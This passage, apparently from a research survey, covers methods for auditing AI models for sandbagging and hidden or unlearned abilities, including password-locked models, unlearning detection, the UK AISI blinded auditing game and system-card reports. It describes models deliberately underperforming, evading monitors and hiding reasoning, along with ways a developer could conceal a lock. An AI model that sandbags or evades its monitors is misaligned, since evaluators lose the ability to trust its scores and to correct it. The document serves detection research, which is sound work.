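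A hit shows that a text was in the fine-tuning data but not why, which is the larger difficulty. Exam questions can get in innocently, for instance when somebody copies them into a public collection of practice problems, but a developer might also train on them to raise the score. Membership also can't distinguish a password-locked model from its matched control, which is trained on the same prompts with good answers throughout. Every question would be in the training data of both models, though only the locked model has a hidden ability.

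Evidence about the answers would be more informative. If an auditor found that a model had trained on many exam questions paired with wrong answers, they could reasonably suspect deliberate underperformance, though a careless dataset or an exercise in spotting mistakes could contain the same pairs. It would also be odd for a model to score worse on questions it had trained on than on new ones of equal difficulty, because contamination normally raises scores. But a lock might not produce this difference, because the locks Greenblatt and colleagues built extended to subjects outside their training data.

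No published study appears to have run membership inference on password-locked models. A builder could do so fairly easily by holding out a random half of the locking examples, testing both halves, and repeating the test on a matched control. Existing results suggest that much would depend on the training method. Tice and colleagues used a locked Mistral model trained with LoRA, and EZ-MIA caught only 4.3% of members in a LoRA-trained Llama model of the same size. A developer who expected the test could also train on the locking examples early to make them harder to detect, since Lu and colleagues found that, with a constant learning rate, the examples a model saw last were the easiest to detect.

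## Signs that a model has been made to forget

Membership tests detect texts that fine-tuning has made more probable. Unlearning usually aims to make texts less probable, so an auditor can also look for texts that are suspiciously improbable. If the auditor finds some, unlearning could explain a low score on a dangerous-capability test, but the auditor would still have to work out whether the ability is gone or only suppressed.

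### What unlearning does to probabilities

Most unlearning methods train a model toward two goals at once, which Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_f$ is the text to remove and $D_r$ is text the model should still handle well. The first term is small when the model has forgotten, the second is small when it has kept its other abilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

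Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, so it pushes each logit roughly in proportion to $p_i - y_i$ instead of $y_i - p_i$. The push on the right token's logit is −0.05 when the token's probability is 0.95 and −0.90 once it has fallen to 0.10, so forgetting speeds up as it proceeds. The process has no natural end because the loss can grow without limit. Every other token's logit gets an upward push equal to that token's probability, so the most likely wrong token gets the largest one. The model may therefore become confident in a wrong answer instead of uncertain.

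Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts direct preference optimization (DPO) to use only unwanted answers, without better ones to compare them with. Let $r$ be the probability of an unwanted answer divided by its probability under the original model. The loss given in Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the paper, simplifies to

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta} \ln\bigl(1 + r^{\beta}\bigr)$$

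averaged over the unwanted answers, where $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses. Compared with gradient ascent, the strength of the push is

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

The push is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and each token of a ten-token answer has become ten times less probable, $r$ is $10^{-10}$ and the push has fallen to 0.18. NPO slows down as the answer becomes less probable, which makes it less likely to wreck the model.

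Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. For unwanted text $x$, it pulls the activity $M_\theta(x)$ at a chosen layer toward a fixed random vector $v$, scaled by a constant $c$:

$$\ell_f = \lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert^2$$

The formula does not set the output probabilities directly, but if later layers receive almost the same numbers for every question on the unwanted subject, the probability they give each letter from A to D should barely change between questions, whichever answer is correct. The model would then score about 25% on a test where each letter is correct equally often, and it might choose one letter more often than the others.

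In its original sense, unlearning should leave a model behaving as if it had never seen the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that a model retrained without the data therefore gives a concrete standard for comparison. A made-up example with a ten-digit phone number shows how a method can overshoot that standard.

| Model | Probability of each right digit | Log-probability of the number |
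|---|---|---|
| Trained on the number | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| Never saw the number | 0.10 | −23 |
| Unlearned too aggressively | 0.001 | −69 |

The last model gives the right digits a lower probability than random guessing would, much as a model that scores below chance picks the right letters less often than guessing would. A tester who knows the number could detect this. If unlearning had stopped near −23, it would have left no such sign.

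### Knowledge that comes back

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, divides methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge from the model or only to suppress its effects on behavior. Methods meant to remove knowledge may not do so. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified the weights that encode particular concepts and found that existing methods barely changed them, and mostly kept the model from using them when it answered. Directly disabling these weights did remove the knowledge and made it harder to recover with hostile prompts.

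Further training can undo the suppression. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that fine-tune an unlearned model on outside data, then measure its accuracy on the removed material or on the same subject. If the outside data were unrelated to that subject, fine-tuning could hardly have taught the model the removed material, so any knowledge that returned must already have been in the model, as in password-locked models.

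However, a higher score would not prove that knowledge had come back, because some of the gain could come from disturbing the model's choices. On a four-option test, a model that drops a wrong answer and picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time. Noise injection has the same problem.

Even routine changes to a model can bring removed content back. Qian and colleagues compared two changes made after unlearning: fine-tuning and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Both exposed removed data, and fine-tuning was the greater risk. A developer could test a model honestly after unlearning, then restore part of the removed ability by adapting the model for customers.

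*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, also concludes that the choice of recovery test affects how successful unlearning appears. A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone, especially if nobody has tried to recover it.

### Telling an unlearned model from the original

An auditor may not know whether a developer used unlearning. Chen and colleagues tested whether unlearning can be detected from a model's responses. They gave the same prompts to four models with 7 to 34 billion weights and to unlearned versions of them, then trained a small neural network to tell the two sets of responses apart. Some prompts came from WMDP, which covers the subjects the unlearning targeted, and others from MMLU and UltraChat, which are unrelated to them.

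The classifier received either an embedding of the model's response, which requires only the text, or the model's pre-logit activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its logits.

The team reports over 90% accuracy even on unrelated prompts, but accuracy is lower in some settings. The figures below, from Papernotes, are for classifiers that used only text. Guessing would give 50%.

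| Unlearned model | Classifier trained on responses to | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | WMDP and MMLU | 99–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | WMDP and MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Yi-34B, RMU | WMDP and MMLU | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

NPO was easy to detect because it made the model's writing generally worse. RMU makes narrower changes, and on Zephyr-7B the text classifier was only 54% accurate on MMLU. Classifiers that used pre-logit activations were generally above 90% accurate on unrelated prompts, for RMU as well as NPO. Detection from text was best on the largest model, but size may not be the only reason, since Zephyr and Yi also come from different developers.

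When the classifier was trained only on responses to WMDP questions, it did little better than guessing on other subjects. Training it on an even mixture of WMDP and MMLU largely fixed this. Because the mixture included MMLU questions, UltraChat is the better test of unfamiliar prompts, and accuracy on UltraChat was only 67.6% for Llama.

These figures appear to be for single responses, and an auditor could combine the results from many responses. If errors were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 101 responses at 67.6% accuracy would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But this applies only to telling those two models apart. If the style of a third model that had not undergone unlearning resembled that of the unlearned model, the classifier could mislabel most of its responses, and adding more would only make the wrong result look more certain.

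The activations help explain why the methods differ. Chen and colleagues compared the original and unlearned Yi-34B along the direction in which internal activity varied most, using responses to unrelated prompts. NPO had shifted the activity in the final layer, close to the output. RMU had shifted it in layer 13 but not in the final layer. A nonlinear classifier could still find traces of RMU in the final layer, but a simple average of confidence or entropy might miss them.

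An outside auditor without the original model would have to train the classifier on other models. The team's poster describes detection from activations as generalizing strongly across models, but according to Papernotes, classifiers trained on Llama transferred poorly, and the experiments covered only two unlearning methods and one set of removed content. An auditor facing an unknown method on an unknown model should not expect 90% accuracy.

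### Working out what the model forgot

An auditor can know that a developer used unlearning without knowing which ability to investigate. According to Papernotes, Chen and colleagues found that entropy and a measure of the difference between output distributions could be used to identify removed material with over 70% accuracy. If the error rate is the same for removed and other texts, 70% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, meaning that a removed text is 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as another text.

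A more demanding test is to identify the single question a model has unlearned. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, built 258 unlearned models for this purpose. They mostly used gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on text to keep. In the main experiment, they made each Llama-2-7B model forget one question and its answer by training a LoRA add-on for 600 passes. The tester then received five candidate questions without answers and had to pick the one the model had unlearned.

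The table gives the share of models for which each method ranked the right question first. The easy candidates covered different topics, and the hard ones covered the same topic.

| Evidence used | Easy candidates | Hard candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Best loss over several sampled answers | 22.7% | 20.7% |
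| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the LoRA add-on divided by gradient elsewhere | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The ordinary loss failed because questions differ in difficulty, which is also a problem in membership tests for fine-tuning data. Subtracting the original model's loss raised the success rate on easy candidates to 49.3%.

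With 1,000 candidates, the LoRA ratio still ranked the right question first 98% of the time, while the loss almost never did. In another experiment, Deepak and colleagues used the ratio to pick three likely topics, then searched the questions in those topics. This found the right one among 2,878 questions for 27 of 30 models.

These results depend on access to the model's weights and to a separate LoRA add-on, which a developer can merge into the rest of the model. Deepak and colleagues found the right question in 32.7% of cases when they used only the gradients outside the add-on. They expect the method to generalize to full fine-tuning because the add-on's size made little difference, but they did not test this. The test also assumes that unlearning took place. It would still rank one question first for a model that had unlearned nothing, so the 99% success rate does not measure the false-positive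 rate.

The question was easier to identify when unlearning lasted longer or covered more questions, because the gap between its gradient ratio and the runner-up's grew. Deepak and colleagues suggest training the model on plausible alternative answers instead, to leave it uncertain. That might hide the trace better, but it also resembles how a developer could build a lock from random answers.

### How the loss changes when the wording changes

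*REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) examines variants of a text as well as the text itself. The method creates about 15 variants by replacing some of the tokens with others of similar meaning, and measures the model's loss on each. It then calculates 14 features, such as the average loss and how much the loss varies. A classifier uses these features to label the text as retained, forgotten or never seen by the model.

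Losses on forgotten texts tended to vary less across reworded variants than losses on either retained or unseen texts. For example, a text and three variants might have losses of 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0 after unlearning, compared with 1.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 3.2 for a text the model still remembers. Deepak and colleagues found unusually large gradients at forgotten questions, which is compatible with this finding because those gradients describe changes to the weights rather than to the wording.

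The method needs token probabilities to compute the loss, although Cohen and colleagues call it black-box. It also needs labeled examples, up to 1,000 per benchmark. The table gives the AUC of two kinds of classifier for separating forgotten texts from all others.

| Removed content and method | Logistic regression | Tree-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, ELM | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WMDP, RMU (Llama) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
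| WMDP, SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| News articles, SimNPO | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Fictional authors, 10% removed, SimNPO | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Fictional authors, 5% removed, SimNPO | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Books, SimNPO | 0.59 | 0.57 |

With SimNPO, a simplified version of the unlearning method NPO, the AUC ranged from 0.85 on WMDP to little better than chance on books, so detection depended heavily on the content or the model. Part of the advantage on WMDP may come from differences in wording. WMDP has no separate set of unseen texts, so the team used its test set, which may be worded differently from the removed material. Running the same test on the model before unlearning would show how much this matters.

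The method is also weaker at strict thresholds. At a 1% false-positive rate, the better classifier appears to have detected an average of 28.6% of forgotten texts, and 16.6% when the team reworded them. On books, it detected about 1%, no more than chance.

### Why failing a membership test is not proof of forgetting

Developers often check unlearning by running a membership test on the removed data, and they count the data as forgotten if the test classifies it as non-members. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that this is a mistake, because the test learned to separate members from texts the model never saw, and unlearned data belongs to neither group. Training pushed the model toward members, and unlearning pushed it away from the removed data, while non-members had no direct effect on it.

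In the phone number example, a membership test with its threshold at −10 would classify both −23 and −69 as non-members, although only −23 resembles real ignorance. The −69 would even look like more convincing forgetting. Sun and colleagues prove that the bound on a membership test's error gains an extra term when the audited data differs from the data used to build the test. The extra term loosens the bound, so the test could make more errors, but the proof does not establish how many it makes.

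Their alternative, statistical membership inference (SMI), compares groups instead of single items. It treats the internal features of the removed data, $F_u$, as a mixture of those of members, $F_m$, and non-members, $F_n$:

$$F_u \approx (1 - \rho)F_m + \rho F_n$$

The estimated $\rho$ is the share of examples that look unseen. To test the estimate, the team retrained image classifiers from scratch without some of the pictures, so the correct value for those pictures was 100%. The better version of SMI estimated 90% to 94% without using shadow models, while the shadow-model test by Carlini and colleagues gave 84% to 90%.

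But the mixture formula does not fully solve the problem that Sun and colleagues identify. If we calculate $\rho$ from only the average log-probabilities in the phone example, we get about 3, but a share cannot exceed 1. SMI uses more than averages, but it also limits $\rho$ to between 0 and 1, so no value of $\rho$ can represent data the model has learned to avoid. The team tested SMI only on image classifiers, and a tester needs access to internal features as well as known members and non-members.

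The 2026 competition *SVELA* better shows how well tests work on language models when the tester does not know the unlearning method. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (*SVELA at EVALITA 2026*, 2026) fine-tuned models with 1 and 3 billion weights on biographies of fictional actors, then applied one of five unlearning methods to some of the actors. Teams submitted programs to decide whether a model had retained, forgotten or never seen each actor. The organizers ran these programs on hidden models without disclosing the methods in advance.

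The score was the average F1 over the three classes. F1 combines the share of a class that a program finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. The best programs scored 0.343 on the smaller models and 0.356 on the larger ones. In the data, 64% of actors were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never seen. Guessing at random in those proportions would give F1 scores of about 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20, for an average of 0.333. The best programs scored only slightly higher than that, and their F1 for forgotten actors was below 0.18.

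In their entry, *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli came particularly close to testing whether confidence reveals unlearning. They summarized the logits at each step with statistics that included entropy. They scored 0.318 and 0.328 on whole actors, and 0.288 and 0.284 on single facts, all below random guessing. The models were small, and some of the unlearning may have been too weak to leave much trace, but the results still suggest that the high accuracy in other experiments depends on knowing the model, the method or the kind of text.

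### Other causes of the same trace

To measure false positives, a tester needs models that have had training other than unlearning. Chen and colleagues compared unlearned models with their originals, so their classifier might partly detect any change to a model, not just unlearning. Lin and colleagues found this kind of error in sandbagging detectors, which had learned to recognize models instead of deception. A fair control would be a copy of the original model that was fine-tuned on harmless material for as long as the unlearned model was trained. Deepak and colleagues describe large gradients as a sign of recent intervention, so they too would need to rule out other training on the same questions.

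Refusal training is harder to rule out because it can also make dangerous answers less probable. Yoon and colleagues note that researchers use "unlearning" for privacy deletion, refusal, copyright suppression and correcting outdated facts. These have different aims, so an auditor cannot tell from the word alone what a developer did. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to separate refusal from lost knowledge. The experimenter found a direction in the model's internal activity that controls refusals, removed it, and checked whether the score on the biology part of WMDP rose. A rise would show that refusal had been hiding at least some of the knowledge, but other forms of suppression would remain possible if the score did not rise.

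A developer might also lower the probabilities of certain answers to protect its ownership of a model. *ForgetMark* (2026) describes a way to mark a model by making it unlearn a few chosen answers. The owner can later check whether a suspected copy gives those answers unusually low probabilities. The method chooses answers that the original model gives confidently, because an unmarked model is unlikely to assign them low probabilities. An auditor who came across one of these answers could mistake the mark for a concealed ability.

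The remaining explanation is that the model may never have learned the text, and SVELA suggests that current tests often fail to distinguish this from forgetting. It is better evidence of unlearning if the model gives the text a far lower probability than a model that never learned it would, but setting that baseline requires a model trained on similar data without the text.

Even a perfect test for unlearning would not show whether a developer was being deceitful. Developers have good reasons to remove private data or knowledge of weapons, and many would say so openly. If honest and dishonest developers use the same methods, the test will flag their models equally often, so a flag will have a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of deceit. An auditor can learn more by comparing the signs of unlearning with what the developer disclosed, and by trying to recover the ability through fine-tuning.

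Access to the model from before the unlearning would make both the comparison and the recovery test easier, but it carries a privacy risk. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, found that unlearning can reveal more about the removed text. According to *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, even retraining from scratch can expose the text to anyone who has the logits from before and after. A developer that unlearned personal data would have reason to limit this access to trusted auditors.

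## Blinded audits and tests of real models

In most of the experiments above, the people running the test knew which models had a hidden ability, which makes it easy to keep adjusting prompts and thresholds until the test separates the two groups. In a blinded audit, one team prepares the models and another investigates them without knowing which ones hide anything. The investigators must give a verdict on every model before they learn the answers, as an outside auditor would.

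An audit needs benign models as much as it needs blinding, because an auditor who flags every model will catch all the tampered ones. Taylor and Bloom discuss this in a commentary on the 2025 audit they helped run at the UK AI Security Institute. That audit had both blinded investigators and benign models. They note that an earlier blinded audit, in which investigators looked for a model's hidden objective, had no benign models. Another study, *Poser*, included benign models but had no blinded investigators.

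### The Institute's auditing exercise

Taylor and colleagues had a small team of builders prepare five models, then asked a team of auditors to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were the locked models on which the researchers later tried noise injection. A locked model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, and could score no more than five points below the models they were made from.

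The builders could give any model odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a larger model.

The auditors could compare each suspect with an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they knew was benign. They were not allowed to compare the five suspects with one another, because a real auditor would often have only one. They were also not allowed to work out which original model each suspect came from.

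The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models, but they did not learn their first results before this second round. To win, they had to give each locked model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%. A referee also had to score the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

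| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with language switching | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, padded copy of the trusted model | 95% | 95% |

Before fine-tuning, the auditors classified only Oak correctly. Afterwards, they classified two of the five models correctly, Cedar and Maple, but got Oak wrong. Flagging every model would also have got two right, and flagging none would have got three right.

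The auditors' Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.63 before fine-tuning and 0.45 after. Answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities because the rules required at least 90% for a win, so the Brier scores may make their judgment look worse than it was.

Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The auditors gave a 92% probability that Oak was sandbagging on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test on which the builders had hidden no ability. They gave 75% for the hacking test, where the builders had hidden one. On part of BIG-Bench Hard, Oak scored about eight points below the original model whether it was locked or unlocked, so the auditors may have noticed accidental damage from fine-tuning.

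UK AISI tried ten detection methods in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. Taylor and colleagues list methods based on a model's uncertainty or calibration among those they did not investigate, so the exercise provides no direct evidence about them. But a confidence test would face the same difficulty with benign models, because training that gives a model odd habits could also change its calibration.

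### Why the benign models looked suspicious

Yew is the clearest false alarm. Its output probabilities should have matched those of the trusted model the auditors used for comparison, so no test of outputs could have given them a good reason to suspect only Yew. Yet they found much of Yew's behavior suspicious, such as its habit of repeating commands that had already failed.

Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the auditors' assumption that the suspects were more capable than the trusted model, which made them suspicious when one was not. Suppose the auditors believed that an honest model of Yew's apparent size would do this badly only 5% of the time, and a locked one 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 10, enough to raise a 40% prior probability of sandbagging to 87%. If they had known that Yew was a small model, they might have expected the same poor results half the time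 even if it was honest. The ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 40%.

A model's size is therefore unreliable evidence of how able it should be. Padding is artificial, but a large model can also be weak because its developer trained it badly or on too little data. An auditor would need to know how much ability varies among models of that size with no hidden or suppressed abilities.

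The trusted model's tic-tac-toe results also misled the auditors. The model avoided losing in 97% of games against a perfect opponent, surprisingly good compared with some larger models, including the Mistral model from which the builders made Maple. The builders chose tic-tac-toe partly because this comparison would make an honest larger model look as though it was holding back. The auditors gave a 90% probability that Maple was sandbagging on the game.

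Other false alarms came from reading transcripts. The auditors used AI agents to look for suspicious mistakes, and one agent reported strong evidence that Baobab was sandbagging on the science test GPQA Diamond. The agent cited impossible arithmetic in Baobab's answers. It also suggested that Baobab had aimed for its score of 49.9% because a score near half would look neither too weak nor too strong, but similar reasoning could make almost any score look suspicious.

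The auditors based most of their early verdicts on how the models responded to changes in the prompt. They tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, expecting sandbagging models to improve more than benign ones. But benign models often improved just as much, even with prompts unrelated to the task, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Different benign models also responded to different prompts, so the trusted model's improvement was a poor predictor of how much the others would improve.

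As with noise injection, the best of many runs scores highest partly by luck. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the best of 16 independent runs on 100 questions will typically score about 59%. The auditors suspected Oak on the hacking test after seeing a gain of eight points, which is no larger than the gain of about nine points from luck in this example. Taylor and colleagues say the auditors struggled to repeat the tests often enough to be statistically confident because there were so many combinations of model, task and prompt.

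The most useful evidence before fine-tuning came from probes, simple classifiers that the auditors had trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements using a model's internal activity. Cedar's scores were high across many tests, as they should have been, but the auditors did not rely on them because double negatives had triggered the probe on Baobab and they had no good way to correct for this. Maple's scores were also high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

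The choice of benign models matters. In an easier trial game, the three benign models were unmodified public releases, and in 40 person-hours the auditors gave them only 15%, 15% and 30% probabilities of being locked. They gave 91% to Tarun, a locked model whose code contained obviously deliberate errors, such as multiplying values by 10 for no reason. They missed the other locked model, Beren, giving it 49%. A false-positive rate measured only on unmodified models could therefore greatly underestimate the rate for models with unusual but harmless training.

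In the final game, imitating a weaker model's outputs was enough to defeat the text-based tests. Before fine-tuning, the auditors described Cedar as the only one of the five that should be deployed.

### What one correct demonstration can restore

When the auditors could fine-tune the models, they used a single demonstration for each test. They chose a problem that the model had found difficult and trained the model many times on a correct solution written by Claude Opus 4. They kept the version that scored highest on the test. The rules allowed up to 16 demonstrations, but the auditors expected one to improve benign models less than several would.

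After this training, Cedar scored higher on every test the auditors tried than it had with its password. The auditors raised their probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of Maple.

They ran out of time to train Yew or to use demonstrations of tasks that required tools, such as hacking. They trained Oak on reasoning and coding tasks, but its hacking score did not improve, so they lowered their overall probability for Oak to 49%. When the researchers later gave Oak one correct hacking demonstration, its score rose by about 36 percentage points.

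Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points. The other 23 points gained after fine-tuning probably did not come from removing the lock. The demonstration may have taught Oak how to approach the task, or brought out ability that the password did not. A gain after fine-tuning therefore does not measure how much ability was hidden.

Some benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the trusted model gained 10 on part of BIG-Bench Hard. The rules counted a gap of at least 10 points as sandbagging, so a threshold low enough to catch every locked model that met the rules would also have flagged these two. Keeping the best version from many rounds of training probably inflated the gains.

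Tic-tac-toe was even less useful for telling the models apart. Most models improved greatly after one demonstration, often to nearly 100%. The opponent always responded to the same moves the same way, so a model could succeed every time by copying the demonstrated game.

The auditors hoped that improvement on other tasks would be a clearer sign. After training on one science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on hacking and 41 on tic-tac-toe, as might happen if the training had removed a general habit of underperforming. But this sign could give a false alarm, since a coding demonstration improved the trusted model's reasoning score by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did. It could also miss a model like Oak, which improved very little on other tasks because its lock was so narrow.

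Removing underperformance is easier than proving that it was deliberate. A developer who wants an accurate score can give every model the same training and report the higher result. If a benign model gains 10 points, the developer has still learned more about what it can do. An auditor who wants to prove sandbagging must show that the gain came from a hidden ability rather than, for example, a clearer idea of how to answer.

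Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into using such training to prevent underperformance on dangerous-capability tests. The training may not be possible for open-ended work such as research, because there may be nobody who can write an ideal demonstration. A model might also perform well when it seems to be in training and underperform elsewhere. The locked models did not do this, and they may be easier to unlock than models that choose to underperform.

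UK AISI argues that detecting sandbagging would be worthwhile even if developers could always remove it, because a model that sandbags might be deceptive in other ways. If a developer fine-tunes a model and records only the better score, nobody may find out why the first score was low.

### Asking the models directly

The auditors also tried to get the models to admit that they were sandbagging, but the locked models did not give incriminating answers more often than the benign ones. In 2026, Cooney and colleagues asked the locked models from both games and five ordinary models 11 direct yes-or-no questions. They also questioned Willow, another sandbagging model, which its builders had not finished in time for the final game.

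The questions included whether the model had a secret password and whether it underperformed only on coding tests. Some of these descriptions were true of only some locked models, so a locked model could also answer wrongly by admitting to something it did not do. When the question was whether the model would always try its best, "no" counted as an admission.

| Model | False admissions | True admissions |
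|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary) | 6 of 11 | None possible |
| Llama-3.3-70B (ordinary) | 3 of 11 | None possible |
| Gemma 3 27B (ordinary) | 0 of 11 | None possible |
| gpt-oss-20b (ordinary) | 0 of 11 | None possible |
| gpt-oss-120b (ordinary) | 0 of 11 | None possible |
| Cedar | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Oak | 1 of 8 | 2 of 3 |
| Beren | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Tarun | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Willow | 7 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

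Together, the five sandbagging models admitted to 12 of the 23 things that were true of them (52%) and 15 of the 32 that were false (47%). Their answers revealed very little about what their builders had trained them to do. Willow made almost half of the false admissions, including one that it was trained to attack humanity. Without Willow, the figures are 45% and 33%.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Oak denied that its builders had trained it to imitate a weaker model, and Cooney and colleagues count this denial as correct, although the builders had trained it to do so on hacking tasks.

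All five sandbagging models and both ordinary Llama models answered yes when asked whether their training had taught them to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. Cedar, Oak, Beren and Tarun all come from Llama-3.3-70B, so they may have inherited that answer. Their "yes" provides no evidence of tampering, because the original model is the relevant control and it gave the same answer.

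A question about whether a secret password changed the model's behavior separated them better. Cedar, Beren and Willow answered yes, and none of the five ordinary models did, although Cooney and colleagues count Willow's answer as a false admission. But with only five ordinary models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 45%. The question was also picked as the best of 11 after the answers were known, so it would probably work less well on new models.

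Llama-3.3-70B also made false admissions when Cooney and colleagues asked it 40 questions about each of four hidden habits it did not have, such as inventing citations. It admitted to each habit on seven or eight questions, compared with at most one for two Qwen models.

### Looking for sandbagging in real test runs

None of this shows whether ordinary frontier models sandbag. In a 2025 research update that Bloom and Cooney edited, another team at the Institute looked for signs of sandbagging in the Institute's past tests. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to read 2,700 records of models working on hacking and autonomy tasks between January and March 2025. Claude scored each record three times, and the team used the median.

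The monitor flagged 12 records, or 0.44%, as possible sandbagging. The team checked them by hand and concluded that all 12 were false alarms. They did find two cases in which a model realized it was being tested and three in which a model refused a task. In one case, the model recognized a simulated environment and searched its files for the answer, so it was trying to raise its score rather than sandbag.

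The team created about 100 example records to measure how often the monitor would miss sandbagging. Some came from models instructed to underperform subtly. The monitor caught 84% of the sandbagging examples. If it caught real cases at the same rate, finding none in 2,700 records would suggest that fewer than about 1 in 750 involved sandbagging.

That estimate applies only to sandbagging as overt as in the examples, where the instructions also told the models to leave notes explaining how they were underperforming. A model that did not write down its plan would be harder to catch. In another experiment in the update, a monitor that read a model's written reasoning detected deliberate failures on hacking tasks with an AUC of only 0.74. Bloom and Cooney's update says that the models may not have been sandbagging in the 2,700 records, or that the monitor may have missed it. At the time, the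 team thought frontier models would probably have to reason about sandbagging in writing to do it.

Developers now publish similar checks in system cards, their reports on a model's abilities and safety. According to *Sandbagging*, a third-party summary, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for signs such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. For biology tests, Anthropic used a version of the model trained only to be helpful, because refusals can also lower a score.

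Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. It also reports that the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats these abilities as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the absence of detected sandbagging less reassuring.

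OpenAI tested this more directly by instructing GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. These results show that a frontier model can now do what the Institute's team had considered unlikely in early 2025, but they do not show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.
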